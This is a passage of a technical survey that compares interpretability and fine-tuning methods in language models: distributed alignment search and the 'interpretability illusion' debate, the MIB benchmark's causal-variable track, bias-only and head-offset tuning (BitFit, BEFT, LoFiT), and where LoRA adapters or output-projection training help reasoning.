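Real MLP layers have many dimensions available for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations within it has no effect on anything later in the model.

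Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal of the IOI task at the last token, either in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP or in the residual stream after that layer. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. The patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a share of its original value, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A fall above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

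| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

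The MLP direction fails two tests. It loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output by itself is removed, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both tests.

Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP layer contains two real position signals that normally cancel out, and that patching one of them upsets the balance. The two-dimensional example also allows this reading, since the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have opposite effects on the second entry. The best evidence against it is a control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than the original. The effect therefore doesn't require anything that the layer learned.

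They found the same problem with factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction in an MLP layer could make the model give another landmark's location, but the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. They also showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 are nearly equivalent to changing the activation along one direction, and that a crucial part of this direction also lies in the null space. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing gives little sign of the fact.

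### The reply and the recommended checks

The five researchers who developed DAS and two others reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these results are ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. The directions along which activations vary need not match the directions that later weights read, so a direction that the model really uses may have a large component in the null space.

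Wu and colleagues give the example of a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into three neurons $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third neuron carries the signal, but four fifths of its direction's squared length is in the null space. Patching the third neuron from a run with $x=5$ into one with $x=1$ gives the output 5. When they patch only the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, they get 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

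But the 1.8 depends on leaving that part at its reduced length of 0.45. To patch along a direction, we first have to scale it to length one, which gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$. The activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, so the new output is

$$1 + \frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\sqrt5 = 5$$

Rescaling closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would widen it. The third neuron passes the test after all, but so does the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because the output weights respond to only one direction and both candidates have a part along it. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. Wu and colleagues are still right that a large null-space part alone proves nothing; it matters whether the effect remains when that part is removed.

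They also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right. In their own work on Alpaca, a larger model, DAS typically reached about 85%. This is a fair criticism of the IOI example. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half the logit difference still matters. A strict accuracy threshold would have excluded their MLP direction, but not the directions for facts, which did change the model's answers.

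Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking more than the final output. Everything that earlier layers have written at a token is in the stream there, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch at that token. Their own checks make a useful list:

- Patch the whole component as well. A direction with a large effect inside a component with none is suspicious.
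- In an MLP layer, remove the null-space part, rescale the rest and patch again.
- Compare how far apart real prompts are along the null-space part and along the rest. If only the null-space part separates them, the rest is dormant.
- Test on new names and sentence templates. DAS overfitted when the training prompts contained only a few names.
- Find the components that write to the direction and those that read it. The residual-stream direction received its signal from the S-inhibition heads, and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

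Attention heads are less prone to this problem than MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix maps 64 dimensions to 768, so it normally has no null space. Part of a head's output may still have no effect on later layers, so the remaining checks apply to heads too.

### The causal-variable track of MIB

The MIB benchmark has a circuit track, which compares ways of ranking components, and a track for finding variables. The second track gives each method an algorithm and pairs of prompts, and scores the method by interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. The variables include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the carried digit in two-digit addition, and the continent, country and language of a city.

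Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the whole activation and with three methods that select from an existing set of features. The three sets were the activation's raw dimensions (which they call neurons), its principal components, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item has a recognisable meaning. For each set, they trained a mask to pick the features that best matched the variable.

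The table shows accuracy in percent for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Whole stream | Raw dimensions | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option (simple colour questions) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Position of the right option (ARC science questions) | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
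| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Carried digit | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

DAS leads in every row, and in most of the comparisons on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, partly because it can fit its directions to the variable, while the other methods only choose among existing features. Half of the city prompts ask about an attribute that the swap shouldn't change, so the baseline accuracy without intervention is about 50%. At 58%, DAS has only partly separated a city's country from its other attributes.

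The results for the carried digit depended heavily on the choice of prompt pairs. When the source prompts differed only in whether they had a carry, Llama's last token seemed to hold the carry. But in those pairs, the carry also determines the tens digit of the answer, and the method had probably found that digit instead. The method failed completely with random source prompts. The model may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures.

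Averaged across layers, SAE features did worse than raw dimensions for every variable on both models with SAEs. One handicap is that an SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. The experiment carries over the base prompt's reconstruction error unchanged, so any part of the variable in that error keeps its old value. The variables tested were also ones the researchers had already named. SAEs might still help suggest variables that nobody has thought of, but these results give little reason to use SAE features when the variable to change is already known.

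Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS in two ways for the 2025 shared task. One version adds a small non-linear network during training, and the other adds only a tanh function, which squeezes values to between −1 and 1. Arad and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B, the tanh version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. The version with the small network did about equally well. Gains on multiple choice were at most four points, and the tanh version didn't improve on DAS for the carried digit.

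Citing Sutter and colleagues, Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. The similar results of the two versions are somewhat reassuring, since the simpler one is less able to find a variable that isn't there. A stronger check would be to run both on a model with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with an MLP layer.

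### Heads and subspaces compared

MIB doesn't allow a direct comparison of heads with the residual stream. It tests heads only on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using squared error, and tests the residual stream on every other task, using accuracy. It does compare whole heads with subspaces of the same heads' outputs.

| Signal from the S-inhibition heads | Error, whole heads | Error, raw dimensions | Error, DAS |
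|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the repeated name | 2.45 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| Identity of the repeated name | 2.82 | 2.35 | 2.08 |

Subspaces do better for both signals, though for position the improvement over three whole heads is small. The identity result is harder to interpret because reversing that signal should change the logit difference by only 1.54. An intervention that did nothing would therefore have a squared error of about $1.54^2 = 2.4$, plus noise, on the pairs where the signal changes. The same calculation for position gives 16, so all three methods clearly captured some of the position signal.

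A subspace gives more precise control than a set of heads when the same heads carry several variables and we want to change only one. It is also useful when many heads write the same signal, because one patch after the last of them can change all their contributions, including those of any backups among them. The single direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream switched about three quarters of GPT-2 small's answers, more than swapping the whole stream did. They had used DAS to select it for this effect, whereas the residual-stream directions in the steering comparisons mostly came from probes or average differences. The weak results in those comparisons are therefore little evidence of what the best direction in the stream could do.

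DAS requires more supervision than patching a head. Patching needs pairs of prompts and a score, but no training. DAS also needs a proposed variable, the correct output for every swap, and enough pairs to train on. Mueller and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples each for cities, addition and IOI, about 9,000 for ARC and about 300 for the simple colour questions. They also had to search over layers and tokens.

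The size of the subspace is another choice. Researchers working with Llama used 16 dimensions for the position of the right option, an eighth of the size of one head. For the answer letter they used 2,048 dimensions, which is half the residual stream and the size of 16 heads. An intervention that large is hardly more precise than replacing a few heads. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that avoids a separate search over sizes by learning the size along with the directions.

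DAS requires a proposed variable, while a search over heads needs only two prompts on which the model behaves differently. The two methods also work well in sequence, because head patching can show the layer and token where a signal arrives, leaving DAS far fewer places to search.

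## Trained bias terms, head offsets and adapters

Researchers can also train an intervention on a task by gradient descent while keeping most or all of the model's weights fixed. The smallest such interventions are constant vectors, added as bias terms, as offsets at selected heads or as a single vector in the residual stream. Whether these vectors are trained matters much more than where they are added. Adapters are larger and add a trained correction to whole weight matrices. They seem to work better in MLP layers, although one study attributes a model's ability to reason to a matrix in the attention layer.

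### What an attention bias can change

Let $q_i$ be a head's query at the current position, and let $k_t$ and $v_t$ be its key and value at position $t$. Suppose we add a trained vector $b_K$ to every key. In a model without rotary position encoding, the score for position $t$ becomes

$$\frac{q_i\cdot(k_t+b_K)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_t}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q_i\cdot b_K}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The last term doesn't depend on $t$, so every position gains the same amount. The softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the attention weights stay the same. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 5, 4 and 3. A key bias therefore does nothing at all.

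A query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q\cdot k_t/\sqrt d$ to the attention score for position $t$. This amount differs between positions, so the bias gives the head a fixed preference for certain keys, whatever the current token is. If it adds 2 to the third score in the example, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

A value bias $b_V$ passes straight through, because the attention weights sum to one:

$$\sum_t A_{it}\,(v_t+b_V) = \sum_t A_{it}\,v_t + b_V$$

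The output matrix turns a value bias $b_V$ into the constant vector $W_O b_V$, which the layer adds to the residual stream at every token. A value bias is therefore equivalent to a constant offset at a head. Training the value biases of a whole model amounts to applying Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) at every head, with learned vectors instead of average differences.

In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) give these derivations and show that a bias on the output projection can reproduce any set of value biases. They trained each kind separately on film reviews with OPT-1.3B, an older Meta language model, and the average accuracy over five runs was 93.1% for value biases and 93.0% for output biases. In models whose heads share values, value biases can't reproduce every output bias. Llama-3.1-8B has eight sets of values with 128 entries each, so its value biases can reach at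 most 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, while an output bias can reach all of them.

Huang and colleagues don't treat rotary position encoding, which most current language models use. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the model adds the key bias before this rotation, the score (leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$) is

$$q_i^{\top}R_{t-i}\,(k_t+b_K) = q_i^{\top}R_{t-i}\,k_t + q_i^{\top}R_{t-i}\,b_K$$

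where $R_{t-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The last term now varies with distance, so it no longer cancels. In these models, a key bias can make a head attend more to nearby tokens, for example, or to tokens a certain distance back.

Besides Llama, PaLM and OLMo, Huang and colleagues list Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-Coder as models without attention biases. The older BERT, RoBERTa and OPT have them. Qwen2.5 has biases on its queries, keys and values, but Qwen3 does not. OpenAI's gpt-oss models still have attention biases. These differences matter little for training, because one can add a bias of zero to any model and train that bias from there.

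### BitFit and the choice of bias

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the bias terms of BERT models. With small or medium amounts of data, this did about as well as training the whole model, and sometimes better. They took this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly exposes what a model has already learned. With more data, BitFit was competitive with other methods that train few parameters.

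*Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that RoBERTa-base averaged 85.2 with BitFit and 86.4 with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. BitFit scored higher on RTE (81.5 against 78.7), which has about 2,500 training examples, and lower on MNLI (84.7 against 87.6), which has about 390,000.

BitFit trains every bias at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. Ben-Zaken and colleagues compared how far the biases moved during training and found that query biases moved more than value biases. But when Huang and colleagues trained each kind separately, value biases worked better. How far a parameter moves in training is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes.

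The table gives their results for OPT-6.7B with little training data. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, trained about 30 times as many parameters as each kind of bias.

| Task | No training | Key bias | Query bias | Value bias | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.2 | 61.2 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 55.2 | 54.8 | 62.4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 59.5 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
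| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 36.5 | 37.4 | 75.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 17.7 | 16.8 | 27.9 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

The key bias behaves as the derivation predicts. In OPT, which doesn't use rotary encoding, training the key bias never moved a score more than three points from the untrained model's, across 11 tasks and two model sizes. The key-bias scores on BERT look better, at 77.2% for film reviews, but Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of BERT. The classifier probably achieved that score using unchanged activations.

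They attribute the weakness of query biases to the shape of the softmax, since most attention weights are close to 0 or 1, where a small change in the scores has almost no effect. This is true at the start of training, but a query bias can grow until it does change the weights. Query biases did raise the SQuAD score from 36.5 to 75.5. A value bias can change the residual stream more easily because its effect doesn't depend on the attention weights.

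The comparison with LoRA is less secure. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the value bias scored 65.2 and LoRA scored 50.4, no better than guessing. LoRA's low score suggests its training went wrong, and better settings might have changed the result. On another task, CB, the value bias scored 96.4 and LoRA 75.0, but the value bias averaged only 82.1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5.

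Huang and colleagues also added biases to Llama-2-7B, which does use rotary encoding. Value biases again did best, scoring 89.4 on SQuAD, compared with 88.0 for query biases and 82.0 for key biases. Key biases came much closer to the others than in OPT, as one would expect if they no longer cancel. But there is no score for the untrained Llama, so the improvement may have another cause.

### LoFiT: offsets at selected heads

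If a value bias is a constant offset at a head, one can save parameters by training it at only a few heads. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, do this in two steps:

1. Give every head a vector of scaling factors $A$, which changes its output $z$ to $(1+A)\odot z$ (where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). Train these factors on the task with a penalty that keeps most of them small, and select the 3% of heads whose vectors are longest.
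2. Discard the scaling factors. Train an offset $v$ for each selected head, so that its output becomes $z+v$.

They tested Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, with at most 500 training examples per task. The tasks were TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (reasoning from a counterfactual statement in the prompt) and CLUTRR (working out how two members of a family are related). To test the first step, they also trained offsets at the same number of heads, chosen either at random or by ITI's probes.

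The table averages their published scores over the three models. The last column gives the gain from training random heads as a share of the gain from training LoFiT's heads.

| Task | No training | Random heads | ITI's heads | LoFiT's heads | Random heads' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (one right option) | 29.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 78% |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 90% |
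| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 98% |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 89% |

Random heads achieve about 90% of the improvement. Selecting heads helps on TruthfulQA but hardly at all on CLUTRR, where the heads ITI selects do worse than random ones.

In the same data, ITI scores 47.6 on these three tasks with its usual average differences, which are not trained. Training offsets at the heads ITI selects raises this to 71.9, and switching to LoFiT's heads adds only another 1.5 points. Differences in performance between ITI and other steering methods may therefore come more from how researchers found the vectors than from where they added them.

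One of the other baselines is close to a fair comparison of heads with the residual stream, which the steering experiments lacked. It picks one layer by probe accuracy and trains offsets at all of that layer's heads. In Llama 2-7B, each layer has 32 heads, and doing this amounts to adding one trained vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream. LoFiT also trains offsets at 32 heads, but spreads them over several layers. It averaged 73.7 on this model, compared with 70.7 for the single layer and 68.8 for random heads.

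With equal numbers of trained parameters, chosen heads beat a single vector in the residual stream by three points, while random heads do slightly worse than that vector. The choice of layer also matters. In Llama 2-13B, training the vector at the layer with the best probe raised TruthfulQA only from 29.1 to 31.5, while random heads reached 54.3. Trying several layers might have narrowed the gap.

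On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, offsets at heads chosen for a different task did significantly worse, by up to 10 points, than offsets at heads chosen for the task itself. In Llama 2-13B, some sets of heads chosen for other tasks did worse on TruthfulQA than random heads. The heads for a task were mostly in neighbouring layers, and different tasks often favoured different layers. Yin and colleagues also found that drawing the same number of random heads from every layer worked worse than drawing them without that restriction, so an even spread across layers doesn't explain why random heads are useful.

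With 10% of the heads, LoFiT did about as well as LoRA on these tasks. LoFiT averaged 74.1 on Llama 2-7B, compared with 72.6 for LoRA, and 75.9 on Gemma-7B, compared with 77.1 for LoRA. These averages include a second TruthfulQA score. On commonsense and mathematics questions, LoRA scored 1.3 points higher on both Llama models.

Yin and colleagues say that LoFiT learns up to 200 times fewer parameters, but that figure includes only the final offsets. With the scaling factors from the first step included, LoFiT trains about 3% as many parameters as LoRA and about half as many as RED, which trains scaling factors and biases throughout the network.

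Offsets also seem to do little harm to performance on other tasks. After training on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2-7B scored 40.5 on MMLU with LoFiT, 41.0 with LoRA and 35.4 with RED, compared with 40.3 before training. LoRA lowered the model's score on a set of trivia questions by three points, while LoFiT did not lower it.

### One vector per layer for mathematical reasoning

Constant vectors can also improve long chains of reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer, added it to the residual stream at the end of that layer, and kept the original weights fixed. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of these vectors with 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 trained parameters.

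They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it contains the right answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The table gives accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

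| Model and dataset | No training | One vector per layer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
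| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

Much of the early improvement in the rise from 0.6% to 73.8% may come from learning the answer format, because a base model that solves a problem but doesn't put the answer in a box scores zero. The rise is therefore probably not mainly a gain in mathematical ability. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better evidence, because that model already scored 66.0% on GSM8K before training. On that model, the vectors matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and achieved about 92% of its gain on MATH.

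On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors beat full fine-tuning on MATH by seven points. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of training few parameters. Full fine-tuning may also have needed different settings, and they acknowledge trying only a narrow range.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens skills the model already has. This conclusion rests on their stated assumption that a constant vector can only amplify existing features. The assumption seems reasonable, since the vector is the same for every problem and so can't contain the steps of any particular solution. But later layers respond to the vector differently in each context, so "amplifying a feature" may include quite complicated changes in behaviour.

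The vectors were interpreted by asking a language model to group the 50 vocabulary items closest to each one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the items for layer 17 included words about correctness and proof, those for layer 30 included connectives such as "because" and "therefore", and those for layer 2 included programming terms and names of people. A language model asked to find themes in a list will usually find some, so repeating the procedure with random vectors would have been a useful control.

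Sinii and colleagues trained vectors only in the residual stream, so their experiment did not test heads. Training value biases at the same layers would be an easy comparison, and the results for constant offsets suggest that these biases would do nearly as well as the vectors.

### Adapters on attention and MLP matrices

A constant vector adds the same thing to the stream for every input. An adapter can add something different for each input, because it changes the weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

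$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The number $r$ is the rank, and a higher rank means more trainable parameters.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA at the usual ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that the two match under conditions that include having enough adapter parameters for the dataset and applying LoRA to all layers, especially the MLP layers.

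The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training attention-only, MLP-only and combined adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, each at a range of learning rates so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the comparison. Attention-only adapters did clearly worse than MLP-only adapters, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit.

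Attention-only adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion), so size doesn't explain the difference. MLP adapters also did better in a mixture-of-experts model (Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP parts for each token), on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

This is the best-controlled comparison of attention and MLP layers as places to train weights, because it matches the number of trained parameters and tunes each side separately. The MLP layers are much bigger, though, so the adapters still act on matrices of unequal size. Thinking Machines Lab suggest this may explain the result. In their explanation, early fine-tuning depends on the dot products of gradients from different training examples, and the layers with the most weights contribute most to those products,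 so adapters on the largest layers come closest to full fine-tuning. They didn't test this explanation separately.

A developer at Hugging Face ran a smaller test of the same claim, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Method comparison*. Rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices reached 48.2% accuracy, and rank-10 adapters on the MLP matrices, with about the same number of parameters, did better. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, repeats the advice to adapt all layers. Its experiment compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, so it adds no evidence about where to place adapters.

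Thinking Machines Lab also suggest why so few parameters are enough in reinforcement learning. If each attempted solution earns a reward of 0 or 1, it provides at most about one bit of information, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits. In their experiments, rank-1 adapters, with about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, matched full fine-tuning. The same reasoning would help explain why Sinii and colleagues' much smaller vectors came so close to matching it.

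### The output projection and reasoning

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, seem to contradict the advice on adapters. They hypothesise that the attention layer's output projection, $W_O$, is the most important component for reasoning and perhaps the only one responsible for it. They support this with four tests.

First, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions of them fine-tuned on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. In most pairs, the output projection had changed more than any other kind of matrix, and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models it had changed at least twice as much. But as the query biases showed, parameters that change a lot in training aren't necessarily the ones that help most.

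The second test copied only the output projections of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved two, the merged model six and the reasoning model seven. Copying either the query, key and value matrices or the MLP layers instead produced a model that solved none.

This result is striking for a model that was not trained after the merge, but it may show only that the new output projections are compatible with the old weights. The model with the new MLP layers produced repeated, meaningless phrases, so the merge had broken it, and its score is weak evidence of what the MLP layers had learned. The benefit of copying the output projections also disappeared in models with about 7 billion parameters.

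The third test is the most relevant to training. Shao and Wu fine-tuned several versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, updating only some parts of the model in each. They also trained the normalisation parameters in every version.

| Trained parts | Trainable parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and output head | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
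| The same, plus output projections | 3.2 billion | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus all other attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projections clearly helps. On AIME it matches training everything, with 11 of 30 problems solved, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it achieves only a third of the improvement from training everything. The experiment's main weakness is that no version trains the MLP layers without the attention layers, so it doesn't show that training the output projections works better than training the MLP layers.

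In the fourth test, Shao and Wu disabled one kind of matrix at a time in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B and checked whether the model could still hold a conversation. The model stayed coherent when they set the output projections to zero, but produced nonsense when they did the same to any MLP matrix. They conjecture that output projections handle reasoning and the other components handle conversation.

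Zeroing $W_O$, however, removes the attention layer's whole output. Zeroing the value matrices does the same, and it also left the model coherent. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish the role of $W_O$ from that of the value matrices. It shows only that the model can converse without attention in those blocks, which is consistent with the pruning results for whole attention layers. Zeroing the query or key matrices did produce nonsense, probably because the heads then average over all positions and pass on the wrong information instead of none. The published results come from one conversation, though Shao and Wu report similar patterns in others. They didn't measure the model's reasoning after zeroing the matrices, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

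### Do the two findings conflict?

The experiments are compatible, because only one of them compares attention with MLP layers. Training output projections may be enough to teach a model a style of reasoning from 1,000 examples, even if training MLP layers would work better or require fewer parameters.

The stronger hypothesis, that the output projection is the most important component for reasoning, conflicts with the adapter results. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters did worse on reasoning data and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The lab's published parameter counts fit adapters on all four attention matrices, so the attention-only adapters did worse even with the output projection included.

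The studies differ in ways that could matter. Shao and Wu trained the full matrices along with the embeddings and output head, while LoRA trains low-rank corrections. Thinking Machines Lab mostly measured how well the model predicts held-out text, whereas Shao and Wu counted correct answers. A model that learns to write longer solutions could produce more correct answers without getting much better at predicting text.

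An MLP-only version of the third test would settle most of this. The output projections of Qwen2.5-32B have about 1.7 billion weights, as many as the MLP layers in four of its 64 blocks. For a fair comparison, Shao and Wu could train adapters with the same total number of parameters on the MLP layers of every block, along with the same embeddings, output head and normalisation parameters. If training the output projections still gave higher scores on AIME and GPQA, the hypothesis would be much better supported.
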